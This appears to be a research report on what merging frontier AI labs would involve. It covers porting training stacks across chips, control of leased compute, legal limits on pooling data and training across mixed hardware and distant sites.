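A merger would be much easier if the same PyTorch program ran well on every chip. Google is trying to make PyTorch programs run well on TPUs, mainly to win customers from Nvidia. In principle, its TorchTPU project lets developers move a PyTorch program to TPUs by naming "tpu" as the device. TorchTPU translates PyTorch's operations into a form that XLA can compile. It also combines small operations into larger ones as the program runs, which makes programs at least 50% faster than running each operation separately, according to Basile and colleagues.

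Help Net Security reports that TorchTPU reached up to 52% utilization when training Qwen 3 8B, meaning the chips did about half the useful arithmetic they theoretically could. Speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. These are Google's own figures, and a model with 8 billion weights is small by frontier standards. Without a JAX result for the same model, it is hard to tell how much speed PyTorch users lose by not using JAX. TorchTPU's link to VeRL, a popular reinforcement learning framework, was still a preview in October 2026.

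Amazon released a similar tool for Trainium, TorchNeuron, a day before Google published TorchTPU, according to UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips*. Inference software is converging too. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, now uses the same route to run PyTorch and JAX models on TPUs. But the developers of SGLang, a competing program, chose to keep its JAX version and add a separate one for PyTorch (LMSYS, 2026).

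An earlier tool, PyTorch/XLA, already let people run PyTorch on TPUs, and PyTorch announced in its documentation in May 2026 that TorchTPU would replace it. Business Standard reported on TorchTPU in December 2025, and Google published the code ten months later. So even Google, which designs the chip and its compiler, needed at least ten months, longer than the seven-month break-even delay for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A lab that merged now would have TorchTPU from the start but would still have to adapt its private code.

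### One stack, several, or a shared upper part

A merged lab would have three main options.

| Policy | Main cost | Main risk | Chips left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port everything to one stack | Rewriting the code of every lab but one | A mistake in the port harms every later model | All incompatible chips, until the lab replaces them or rents them out |
| Keep several stacks | A full team for each stack, and several versions of every new idea | The versions drift apart | None, but a run would normally use only one make of chip |
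| Share only the upper layers | Moving all model code to one framework, plus specialists for each chip | The shared code runs slowly or wrongly on some chips | None in principle, though some may run well below full speed |

Porting everything to a single stack could leave a large part of the fleet unused. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic merged and adopted a stack that ran only on Nvidia chips, at least 35% of their compute would sit idle. Anthropic's TPUs and Trainium chips would add to the idle share. These estimates use Epoch AI's figures for compute at the end of 2025 and assume that all of DeepMind's chips are TPUs. The break-even delay would drop from 7 months to at most 4. A stack that ran only on TPUs would be no better, since OpenAI has 39% of the total compute.

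These losses would be temporary. The old stacks could keep serving existing products on the incompatible chips, or the merged lab could rent those chips to somebody else. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and the lab bought only Nvidia chips from then on, DeepMind's current TPUs would make up 14% of the fleet after one year and 6% after two. But Nvidia might not be able to deliver enough chips to replace the TPUs that Google would otherwise have built.

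Keeping several stacks is the quickest way to start because nobody has to rewrite anything, but it creates more work later. If a researcher finds a better form of attention on a GPU cluster, the TPU and Trainium teams have to write their own kernels for it and check that it helps as much there. Anthropic's experience shows that one company can serve the same model on three platforms, but its engineers must validate every infrastructure change on all of them. Keeping separate stacks would also limit the gain in training, because the largest run might be little bigger than one OpenAI could do alone.

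Google and Meta engineers favour sharing the upper layers of the stack. In slides for a PyTorch conference, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) called mixed fleets "the new standard" and argued that researchers should write a model once, in PyTorch, and run it on whatever hardware suits it best. Both companies would benefit from this, but the proposal fits what engineers have already managed to share. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, TorchTPU lets vLLM and SGLang reuse their model code and their request scheduling and batching, but the kernels are still specific to TPUs.

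The common framework could also be JAX, which already runs on Nvidia GPUs. DeepMind would then not have to switch. According to Google Cloud, Lightricks, a video software company, ran 40% more training steps a day after moving the code for its 13-billion-parameter video models to JAX on TPUs. Google presumably featured this customer because the move went well.

Sharing the upper layers looks like the best target for most mergers, provided the labs wait until the next model generation to move to one framework. Separate teams could maintain the kernels and compilers while the labs use different chips. A single stack makes more sense for labs that already use mostly the same make of chip.

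### Whether AI agents make porting cheap

All of this would matter less if AI could do the porting. The strongest evidence that it can comes from Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was not a neutral tester.

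He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in parallel. They then worked through Bun's failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

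The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The result also works outside the tests. Willison (2026) found the new version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, as Sumner had claimed.

At the same price per line, porting a training stack of 10 million lines would cost about $3 million, which is very little for a frontier lab. But according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first draft in about two of the 11 days and spent the rest getting it to compile and pass the tests. They could do this so quickly because Bun's tests were so good. On Linux the tests make nearly 1.4 million separate checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version unchanged.

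Even so, Sumner's team later found 19 regressions, things the port had broken. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Only large projects reached the limit. A training stack could easily contain a mistake like this, and a small trial run would not reveal it.

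Parts of a training stack are as easy to test as Bun. Kernels should suit AI agents well, because an agent that ports one can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the results match within a small tolerance, and measure the speed. OpenAI says its models sped up the development of Jalapeño, which took nine months from design to production, so AI may already be useful for work this close to the hardware. Google's TPU agent suite is meant to help customers move PyTorch models to TPUs and fix errors, but it was still a preview in October 2026, and Help Net Security gives no results for it.

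Testing a whole training run is much harder, because a faulty run may produce a working model that has learned only a little less than it should. Nobody knows in advance exactly what loss the correct version would reach, and runs on different chips diverge through harmless rounding. Suppose that the final losses of identical small runs vary by 0.005 (one standard deviation) because of their random starting weights, and that a porting mistake raises the loss by 0.005. Engineers would need about eight runs of each version before the average difference was twice its standard error. If doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.07, this mistake wastes about 5% of the compute. On a training run costing $6.6 billion, the size projected for 2028, that would be more than $300 million.

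Some faults also appear only at full scale, where no lab can afford eight runs. Anthropic's compiler bug depended on the batch size and the model's configuration, and it sometimes produced visibly wrong text. A similar error in training might instead slightly distort the weight updates for weeks without anyone noticing.

AI agents could plausibly cut the time it takes to write a port from a year to a few weeks. The merged lab would still need trial runs to find out whether the new stack trains models as well as the old one, and those runs take the same time on the same chips whether people or agents wrote the code.

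## What contracts and filings show about who controls the labs' compute

A merged lab could lack the right to run its software on many of the chips it was counting on, even after porting all of it. Some labs own very little of the compute that the break-even calculation assumes they would bring with them. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

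The best evidence comes from the documents companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures are more trustworthy than those in a press release. But investors mostly want to know what a company owes and for how long, so filings contain much less about who controls access to the computers.

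### Five layers of control

Several parties usually control a cluster between them, and each can do different things to it.

| Layer | Usual holder | Can the holder switch it off? | Reassign the chips? | Read what runs there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and building | Utility, landlord or site operator | Yes, all at once | No | No |
| Title to the chips | Cloud company, or a finance company that leases them out | Usually only after a default | After a default or when the lease ends | No |
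| Management software | Cloud operator | Yes, machine by machine | Yes | Sometimes |
| Encryption keys and access rights | The lab that rents the chips | Only its own jobs | Only among its own jobs | Yes |
| Weights | The lab | Only by deleting every copy | No, but it can run the model elsewhere | Yes, with the key |

At Anthropic's newer sites, different companies control the first two layers. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that partners run. The partners also find the land and power, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some of the power and building agreements last 20 years, while the chip leases last five. Some planned sites will get their electricity from gas plants next door. Whoever runs such a plant could cut power to the cluster, but couldn't give the chips to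 another lab or see what they were computing.

The chips may belong to yet another company. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stopped paying, the owner would want to lease the equipment to another customer. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks this would be harder with TPUs than with Nvidia GPUs, because fewer companies can use them.

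In an ordinary cloud, the operator's software starts the machines and assigns them to customers, so the operator can cut a customer off in minutes, even if the contract forbids it. Reading the customer's data is harder. Labs can encrypt stored files, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an operator with full access to the machine could then copy them from memory. Some newer chips offer confidential computing, which prevents the operator's software from reading memory while it is in use.

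The lab can keep its encryption keys outside the host's systems. It could then make its stored weights useless to the host by withdrawing the keys, but it could not keep the machines running without the host's consent, so the model can run there only while both agree.

Weights are by far the easiest layer to move. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Shutting down a lab's cluster therefore may not shut down its model, because another host may have a copy.

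### Where the labs' chips are

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, OpenAI has also filed for a stock market listing, but confidentially, and Altman has said the listing will not happen in 2026. So OpenAI's contracts are harder to examine than Anthropic's. The sizes in the table are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

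| Lab | Main hosts | Chips | Owned or leased | Size and disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | Mostly leased | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google | TPUs | Owned by its parent | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Almost all leased | 1.19 million; $900.9 billion of commitments, some for 20 years |
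| Meta | Meta | Mostly Nvidia GPUs, some TPUs | Mostly owned | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Owned by its parent | 0.62 million; leases capacity to Anthropic into 2029 |

In three of these rows, the lab and its main host belong to the same company. If DeepMind's researchers joined a merged lab and Google stayed out, they would bring no chips, because DeepMind has no lease of its own. A merger of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would then pool the compute of only two labs, and the break-even delay would fall from 7 months to about 4.

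### What Anthropic has signed

Most of Anthropic's compute contracts are long-term and hard to leave. The next table uses Tom's Hardware's list, with newer figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Chips | Commitment | Term | Grounds for ending it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Default |
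| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side may give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft; late capacity, block by block |
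| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Missed targets or serious breach by Nscale |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Missed milestones or serious breach by Lambda; either side may end most of it if Lambda cannot lease a site |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | First chips in 2027 | Serious breach by AMD |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would still owe them if a merger made some of these chips redundant.

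Much of this capacity does not exist yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November version of the prospectus depends on conditions or can be cancelled. For example, a supplier may still have to borrow the money for the chips or find a building. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. Adding up the labs' announced deals to estimate a merged lab's compute would therefore count many chips that may arrive late or never.

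Replacing lost capacity is also slow. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, which is longer than most of the break-even delays calculated above. A lab can rent compute at short notice, but Anthropic says the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it received in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long-term contracts.

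### Renting from a rival

Both companies' filings show that Anthropic leases capacity from a direct competitor. In a prospectus filed in May, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX reported that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II data centre while leasing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic.

The start of this deal is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly one company can hand a large cluster over to another. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 lease, for more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, on 6 May 2026. By 12 June the described capacity had grown to about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, with delivery increasing over May and June (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The companies therefore planned to transfer, in about two months, more chips than most labs had ever put into one cluster. A merger might lack the advantages they had, which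 were a willing owner, a site controlled by one company, and Anthropic's existing software for Nvidia GPUs.

Anthropic rents compute from a rival, SpaceXAI. IDC (2026) reports that Anthropic chose it over specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda because it wanted a larger, more concentrated block of chips, power and networking. Few sellers offer such a block, and some of those that do also train frontier models.

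The terms also let SpaceX end the contract. Under the June version, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. The October version raised the monthly payment from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion at full delivery. It also bars both sides from giving notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could take back the first part of the capacity in the spring of 2027 and the rest by about the end of June. Asked about a rumour that the contract would end in mid-2027, Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Neither company had confirmed the rumour, and no cancellation notice had been reported.

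SpaceX told the SEC in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. This is plausible because many companies want Nvidia GPUs. But SpaceX had a reason to make redeployment sound easy, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts.

Anthropic's other big compute suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about its business to compete better. They also own part of Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

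These investments give the hosts limited say over a merger. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. One special share, held for the founders, has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The hosts would have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders.

### A merger without the clouds

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merged in early 2027 while all their suppliers stayed independent. Anthropic's side is easier to analyze because its contract terms are public.

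Tom's Hardware estimated the annual cost of Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts. It spread each deal's amount evenly over its term, except for SpaceX's, which it counted at the full monthly rate. With the newer figures, the total is about $104 billion a year, made up of $37 billion for SpaceX, $32 billion for Broadcom, $16.5 billion for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and just under $7 billion for Microsoft.

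The Broadcom leases would be the easiest to bring into a merged company. Anthropic decides what runs on those chips, and the companies that operate the buildings work on its behalf. The owner of the chips might have a right to approve the merger, since equipment leases often require consent when the lessee's ownership changes. Tom's Hardware's list of exit terms includes no such clause, though a short summary could easily omit one. The lenders would probably welcome the merger because the combined company would have two labs' revenue to pay the rent.

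Anthropic could keep its existing capacity at Google, Amazon and Microsoft if it survived as a subsidiary and its contracts allowed a change of owner. The merged lab would need the hosts' cooperation for larger changes, such as connecting clusters in two clouds with a fast private link or swapping capacity between sites. It might also need a host's permission to let OpenAI's staff use machines leased to Anthropic. Microsoft hosts both labs, so it could treat their capacity as one pool. Google would have to decide whether to help its two main rivals work together.

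A friendly host may not be able to offer every type of chip. Amazon designs Trainium and offers it mainly in its own cloud, so the merged lab could not move Trainium jobs to Microsoft without porting them. Google's TPUs used to be just as dependent on its cloud, but Anthropic can now lease them through Broadcom and install them in other buildings. Nvidia GPUs are the easiest capacity to replace because nearly every host offers them.

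SpaceX could leave its contracts once their initial periods ended. It would have a motive, because its own lab would face a much larger competitor and could use the chips to train Grok. But it would give up about $3.1 billion a month from what is probably its largest customer.

Losing suppliers would considerably shorten the merger's break-even delay. If Anthropic still had 68% as much compute as OpenAI, as it did at the end of 2025, and all of it carried over to the merged lab, the break-even delay would be about 4 months. SpaceX accounts for 36% of the yearly payments in this example, and losing the same share of Anthropic's compute would cut the delay to less than 3 months. If only the Broadcom chips carried over, the delay would be about 6 weeks.

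These figures are rough because they use payments to estimate computing power. If SpaceX charges more per chip than the others, losing it would remove less than 36% of the compute. The calculation also leaves out the smaller suppliers and counts all the Broadcom chips as delivered, although most are due from 2027. Still, if a merger's gain is worth only a few months of growth, one supplier's decision could wipe out much of it.

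### Whether the hosts could pool the compute themselves

One could try to avoid these negotiations by approaching the hosts first. The table of labs lists only seven companies as main hosts, and several of them serve more than one lab. If they agreed to let one project use their AI chips, it would have most of the frontier labs' compute without buying any of the labs. The operators can already reassign machines through their management software, and the Colossus deal suggests that a willing owner can transfer a few hundred thousand GPUs within months.

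The same few companies that host the labs' compute could enforce a pause. A host can stop a training run without reading the lab's weights, and no frontier lab could hide a run on tens of thousands of chips from the company that operates them. All the hosts would have to act together, because a lab could copy its latest checkpoint to another site within hours. If the purpose of a merger is to control AI development, an agreement among the hosts might therefore achieve much of that without combining the labs.

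Evicting a lab would do much less for a project that wanted speed. The host would have fast, empty chips, but the lab would still have its keys, weights and training stack. The project would need either the lab's cooperation or its own model and software for each type of chip. Evicting a paying tenant would presumably also be a serious breach of contract, which is the main ground on which Anthropic may cancel its largest cloud contracts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would risk losing $276.2 billion in minimum payments from Anthropic alone.

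The hosts also have other customers to serve. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion in outstanding orders at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's commitment equals about 19% of that. The rest covers all kinds of cloud services, many of which do not use AI chips, but Amazon would have to keep those customers satisfied while it rearranged its data centres. Most of the hosts' AI chips that the labs do not rent are probably already in use.

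A few cloud companies could therefore pool the chips quickly if the labs agreed. Two months looks like a fair estimate only when both the owner and the tenant are willing, as they were in the Colossus transfer. If a tenant resisted, the hosts could still switch off its clusters in minutes, but they would need much longer to put them to equally good use.

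## What licences and privacy rules allow when labs' data are pooled

A lab can copy its data far more easily than it can move chips or port software. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a dataset of 20 trillion tokens is about 80 terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Contracts, copyright and privacy law would determine how a merged lab could use the copy. Published terms and court records show some of what the labs are permitted to do, but they leave large gaps because the labs keep most of their licences with publishers secret. They also can't show how much the data would improve a model.

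The answers differ by kind of data. The table assumes that the labs come under one owner.

| Kind of data | Could the merged lab copy it? | Could it train a joint model on it? | Whose fresh consent might it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Usually | Usually, with the same copyright risks as before | Websites that blocked one lab's crawler |
| Licensed content | Depends on the licence | Only if the licence covers the new lab | The publisher's, often |
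| Users' conversations | Yes | Probably, for users who had notice and didn't opt out | Users', for older chats and some combinations |
| Business customers' data | Only to keep serving them | No | Each customer's |
| Human-written examples and ratings | Yes, if the lab owns them | Yes, if the lab owns them | The vendor's, if it kept the rights |
| RL task environments | Yes, for the lab's own code | Yes, after adapting them | The vendor's, for licensed parts |

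### Web pages, books and paid work

Labs gather public web text with programs called crawlers. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, its crawler, ClaudeBot, reads only publicly accessible pages and obeys websites' requests not to be crawled. A website can block one company's crawler and admit another's, so pooling could give a lab pages whose owners had blocked its crawler. A cautious merged lab would drop any page whose owner had blocked any of its members' crawlers.

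Licensed content is harder to pool. US courts generally treat a non-exclusive copyright licence as personal to the company that signed it, so that company can't transfer it without the copyright owner's permission. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, but in June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that it had taken posts without a licence. If the three labs merged, Reddit could argue that neither licence covered the new lab and ask for a higher fee. A lab that survives the merger as a subsidiary may keep its licences without having to transfer them, but it might still have no right to share the content with its sister labs.

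In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought and train on the scans. One reason was that Anthropic had destroyed the print copies and, as far as the evidence showed, had not shared the scans outside the company. Labs that shared such scans with one another would weaken that defence. The ruling did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files.

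The examples and ratings that labs pay experts to produce should be the easiest data to pool. A lab can require the experts to sign over their rights, and a merged lab could then use the work freely. But if a vendor sold the same dataset to several labs, each lab has only a licence, and pooling their copies would add no new data.

### Users' conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out, and both have reserved the right to transfer personal data in a merger. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose such data to the other party during negotiations and to transfer it to a successor or affiliate. Affiliates, meaning companies under common control, may use it in ways consistent with the policy. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 also covers mergers, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.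 These clauses would help labs under one owner but would do little for a consortium of separately owned labs, which would be neither successors nor affiliates.

Permission to transfer the chats doesn't settle what the merged lab may do with them. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contains a rule called purpose limitation. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Unless it has consent or a specific law to rely on, the company has to weigh five things:

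- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could mean for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Training a joint chatbot is close to the original purpose of training a chatbot, and the policies warn users that a merger could happen. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also allow the company to use chats to develop "other products and services". But people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and someone who chose one company may not want a rival's staff to have those conversations. Anthropic's stated purposes also may not cover a merged lab's new model, which might be neither Claude nor an Anthropic model. The company has told users that it uses their data "solely to make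 Claude better for everyone", and its July 2026 policy refers to improving "Anthropic AI models" instead of "our models", the wording in the previous version.

The argument for compatibility seems somewhat stronger if the merged lab notifies users and lets them opt out before it trains on their chats. The lab would also need a legal basis for the training. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Users can object. A merged lab would have to weigh these again for its larger dataset.

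Even within one lab, permission depends on when a chat took place. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) reports that Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. The opt-out rule that took over in October 2025 covers only new or resumed chats, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. A chat from June 2025 that the user never reopened is therefore usually unavailable for training, while the same person's chat from that November is available unless they opted out. Anthropic also excludes incognito chats and raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, though it may include text that a user pastes into the conversation.

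The labs' deletion rules also differ. Anthropic excludes deleted chats from future training. OpenAI removes deleted data within 30 days, except for chats it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details for training. A merged lab that wanted to apply Anthropic's rule to everyone might be unable to find those chats, because nothing would connect them to the person who deleted them.

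Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that opting out also doesn't remove a user's earlier chats from models Anthropic has already trained or from training runs that have already started. A merged lab could therefore inherit some benefit from chats it is no longer allowed to train on.

Changing the rules for new chats is fairly quick. Anthropic published its July 2026 policy a month before it took effect. Its switch to an opt-out system took about six weeks, including a ten-day delay recorded in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). The labs' products have so many users that the merged lab could soon replace most older chats with new ones collected under a common policy, though it would lose some rare material. A few weeks' notice is short compared with a break-even delay of seven months, and engineers could port software in the meantime.

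### A stricter rule for gatekeepers

If a lab merged with Google, another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, would also apply. It has special rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses depend on to reach customers. In 2023 the European Commission named Google's parent, Alphabet, a gatekeeper for services including Search and YouTube.

Under Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a designated core platform service with personal data from its other services or from third parties, or to use the platform's personal data in services it provides separately. The gatekeeper cannot rely on legitimate interests instead, and if a user refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose more than once in a year. If a merged lab belonged to Google's group, it might need consent from every European user whose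 YouTube history and ChatGPT conversations it wanted to combine.

It is unclear whether putting both in one training set counts as combining them. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, reasoning that Meta was not linking one person's data across the two services. The decision came in urgent proceedings, does not bind the Commission or other courts, and concerned public posts, not private chats. On the court's reading, the merged lab could mix the two sources as long as it didn't match accounts. A personal assistant that used someone's YouTube history to answer their questions would still need consent.

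### Business customers

Business customers have much firmer protection. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may not train models on what these customers submit or the answers they receive. It must keep both confidential, sharing them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them. If Anthropic sold its whole business, the buyer could take over the contracts but would have the same obligations. Anthropic can change the terms with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

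OpenAI likewise may not use business content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Some customers have stronger terms. In a version of the terms published by Carahsoft, a reseller of software to US government agencies, OpenAI also agrees not to use the content for its own "commercial advantage" without permission. A merged lab would have to check each customer's contract.

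A merged lab could most simply get fresh consent by asking for it in the product. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program, in which customers can switch on a setting that lets Anthropic train on their data. A merged lab could offer something similar, perhaps with a discount. Companies that signed up to help one lab could reasonably expect it to ask again before sharing their code with another.

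### Why 20 plus 20 makes 24

Suppose two labs have 20 trillion tokens each, and 80% of each set is also in the other. They share 16 trillion tokens, and each has 4 trillion of its own. The pooled set contains 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 trillion, so each lab gains only 20%. In general, if two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their tokens, pooling them gives each lab 1 − s more data. With 90% overlap, the gain would be 10%.

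Legal restrictions could further reduce the gain from pooling. If licences and customer agreements excluded a quarter of one lab's unshared text, the combined dataset would be 23 trillion tokens, 15% more than the other lab has alone.

Even a small number of added tokens could greatly improve quality. The shared 16 trillion tokens are mostly public web text, which both labs have already used. The unshared part probably includes the work of paid experts, licensed archives and chats that show where a model fails. Labs can also use their best data more than once. Suppose one lab has 40 billion tokens of expert-written solutions, 0.2% of its set, and uses them five times during a run of 20 trillion tokens. They would then make up 1% of the run, or 20% of the last trillion tokens if the lab saved them all for that stage.

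But the data that only one lab has may also include the worst data. Both labs crawl the same web, so much of what only one kept could be spam that the other threw out. The merged lab would have to train small models with and without each portion to find out.

### The work that remains once pooling is legal

The labs would have to start from the text rather than tokenized data, because they use different tokenizers. The same collection of text might come to 20 trillion tokens at one lab and 18 trillion at the other.

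Exact duplicates are easy to remove, since a program can compute a short fingerprint of each document and compare the fingerprints. Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a news article that differ only in the menus around it, take more work. A common method breaks each document into short, overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number that appear in either. If the two copies of the article share 900 runs out of 1,100 in total, their similarity is 0.82, and a lab that set its limit at 0.8 would delete one. It should keep the copy with the clearer permission, which it can do only if every document has a record of where it came from and on what terms.

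Deduplication also has to cover the labs' private tests. If one lab's training data contained questions that another used to measure progress, the joint model would score too well on them, and researchers might not notice.

Each lab will have its own quality filter, often a small model that scores every document. A score of 0.7 at one lab doesn't mean the same as 0.7 at the other, so the merged lab would have to rescore everything. This takes little compute. A filter with 100 million weights needs about two operations per weight per token, or 8 × 10²¹ operations for 40 trillion tokens. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could do this in less than six hours. Deciding which filter to trust takes longer, because it requires trial runs.

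The same is true of the mixture weights, the share of training that a lab gives to each source. If one lab trains on 30% code and the other on 15%, combining their files would produce a mixture that neither had tested. More code might improve the model's programming and slightly worsen its prose, and the best balance could change with the size of the model.

RL environments are the hardest data to reuse because they are programs as well as text. An environment for fixing bugs, for example, contains a code repository, a description of the bug, the model's tools, a sealed-off computer to work on, and a scorer that runs hidden tests. One lab's model may edit files through a tool that takes line numbers, while the other's types commands into a terminal. One lab may score each attempt as pass or fail, while the other gives partial credit and deducts points for long answers. Engineers would have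 to translate the tools, rebuild the sealed-off computer on their own clusters, and convert the scores. They would then run known good and bad solutions through each environment to check that the scorer still scored the good ones higher.

A correctly translated task may also be the wrong difficulty. Many RL methods have the model attempt each task several times and learn from the differences between the scores, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt scores the same. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time for a model that passes half its attempts, but 66% of the time for a stronger model that passes 95%. The merged lab would have to retest its whole collection on the joint model and discard or rewrite much of what had become too easy.

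AI agents could probably do most of this translation for tasks with automatic tests, as they did for Bun. Tasks graded by another model would take longer, because each lab's graders follow its own written rules on matters like tone, caution and when to refuse. The labs would have to agree on what a good answer is before anyone could convert the scores.

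## Experiments on training one model across different chips and sites

A merged lab would have chips of several makes in data centres far apart, and few people have tried to train one model on such a fleet. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that compare a mixed or scattered system with an ordinary cluster. These experiments can show whether a method works, but most used models far smaller than a frontier lab's, and most of the researchers were testing their own methods.

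### Why the slowest chips set the pace

In ordinary synchronous training, groups of chips average their weight changes at every step, so none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

Suppose a merged lab has two pools with the same number of chips. One pool processes 1,000 examples a second and the other 600. If each gets half of a batch of 1,600, the fast pool finishes in 0.8 seconds and waits for the slow pool, which takes 1.33 seconds. Together they process 1,200 examples a second, only 20% more than the fast pool alone. If the fast pool gets 1,000 examples and the slow one 600, both finish in one second, and the total rises to 1,600 examples a second. This is an upper limit, because the pools also need time to exchange their results.

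Exchanging weight changes between distant sites can take longer than the computing itself. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which would take 40 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits a second. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimated a step time of 20 seconds for a model with 671 billion weights. If the larger model also took 20 seconds per step and the sites exchanged changes after every step, the chips would compute for only a third of the time. Exchanging changes once every hundred steps would raise that share to 98%.

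Using ten such links would also help, because it would cut the exchange to 4 seconds and let the chips compute 83% of the time even with an exchange at every step.

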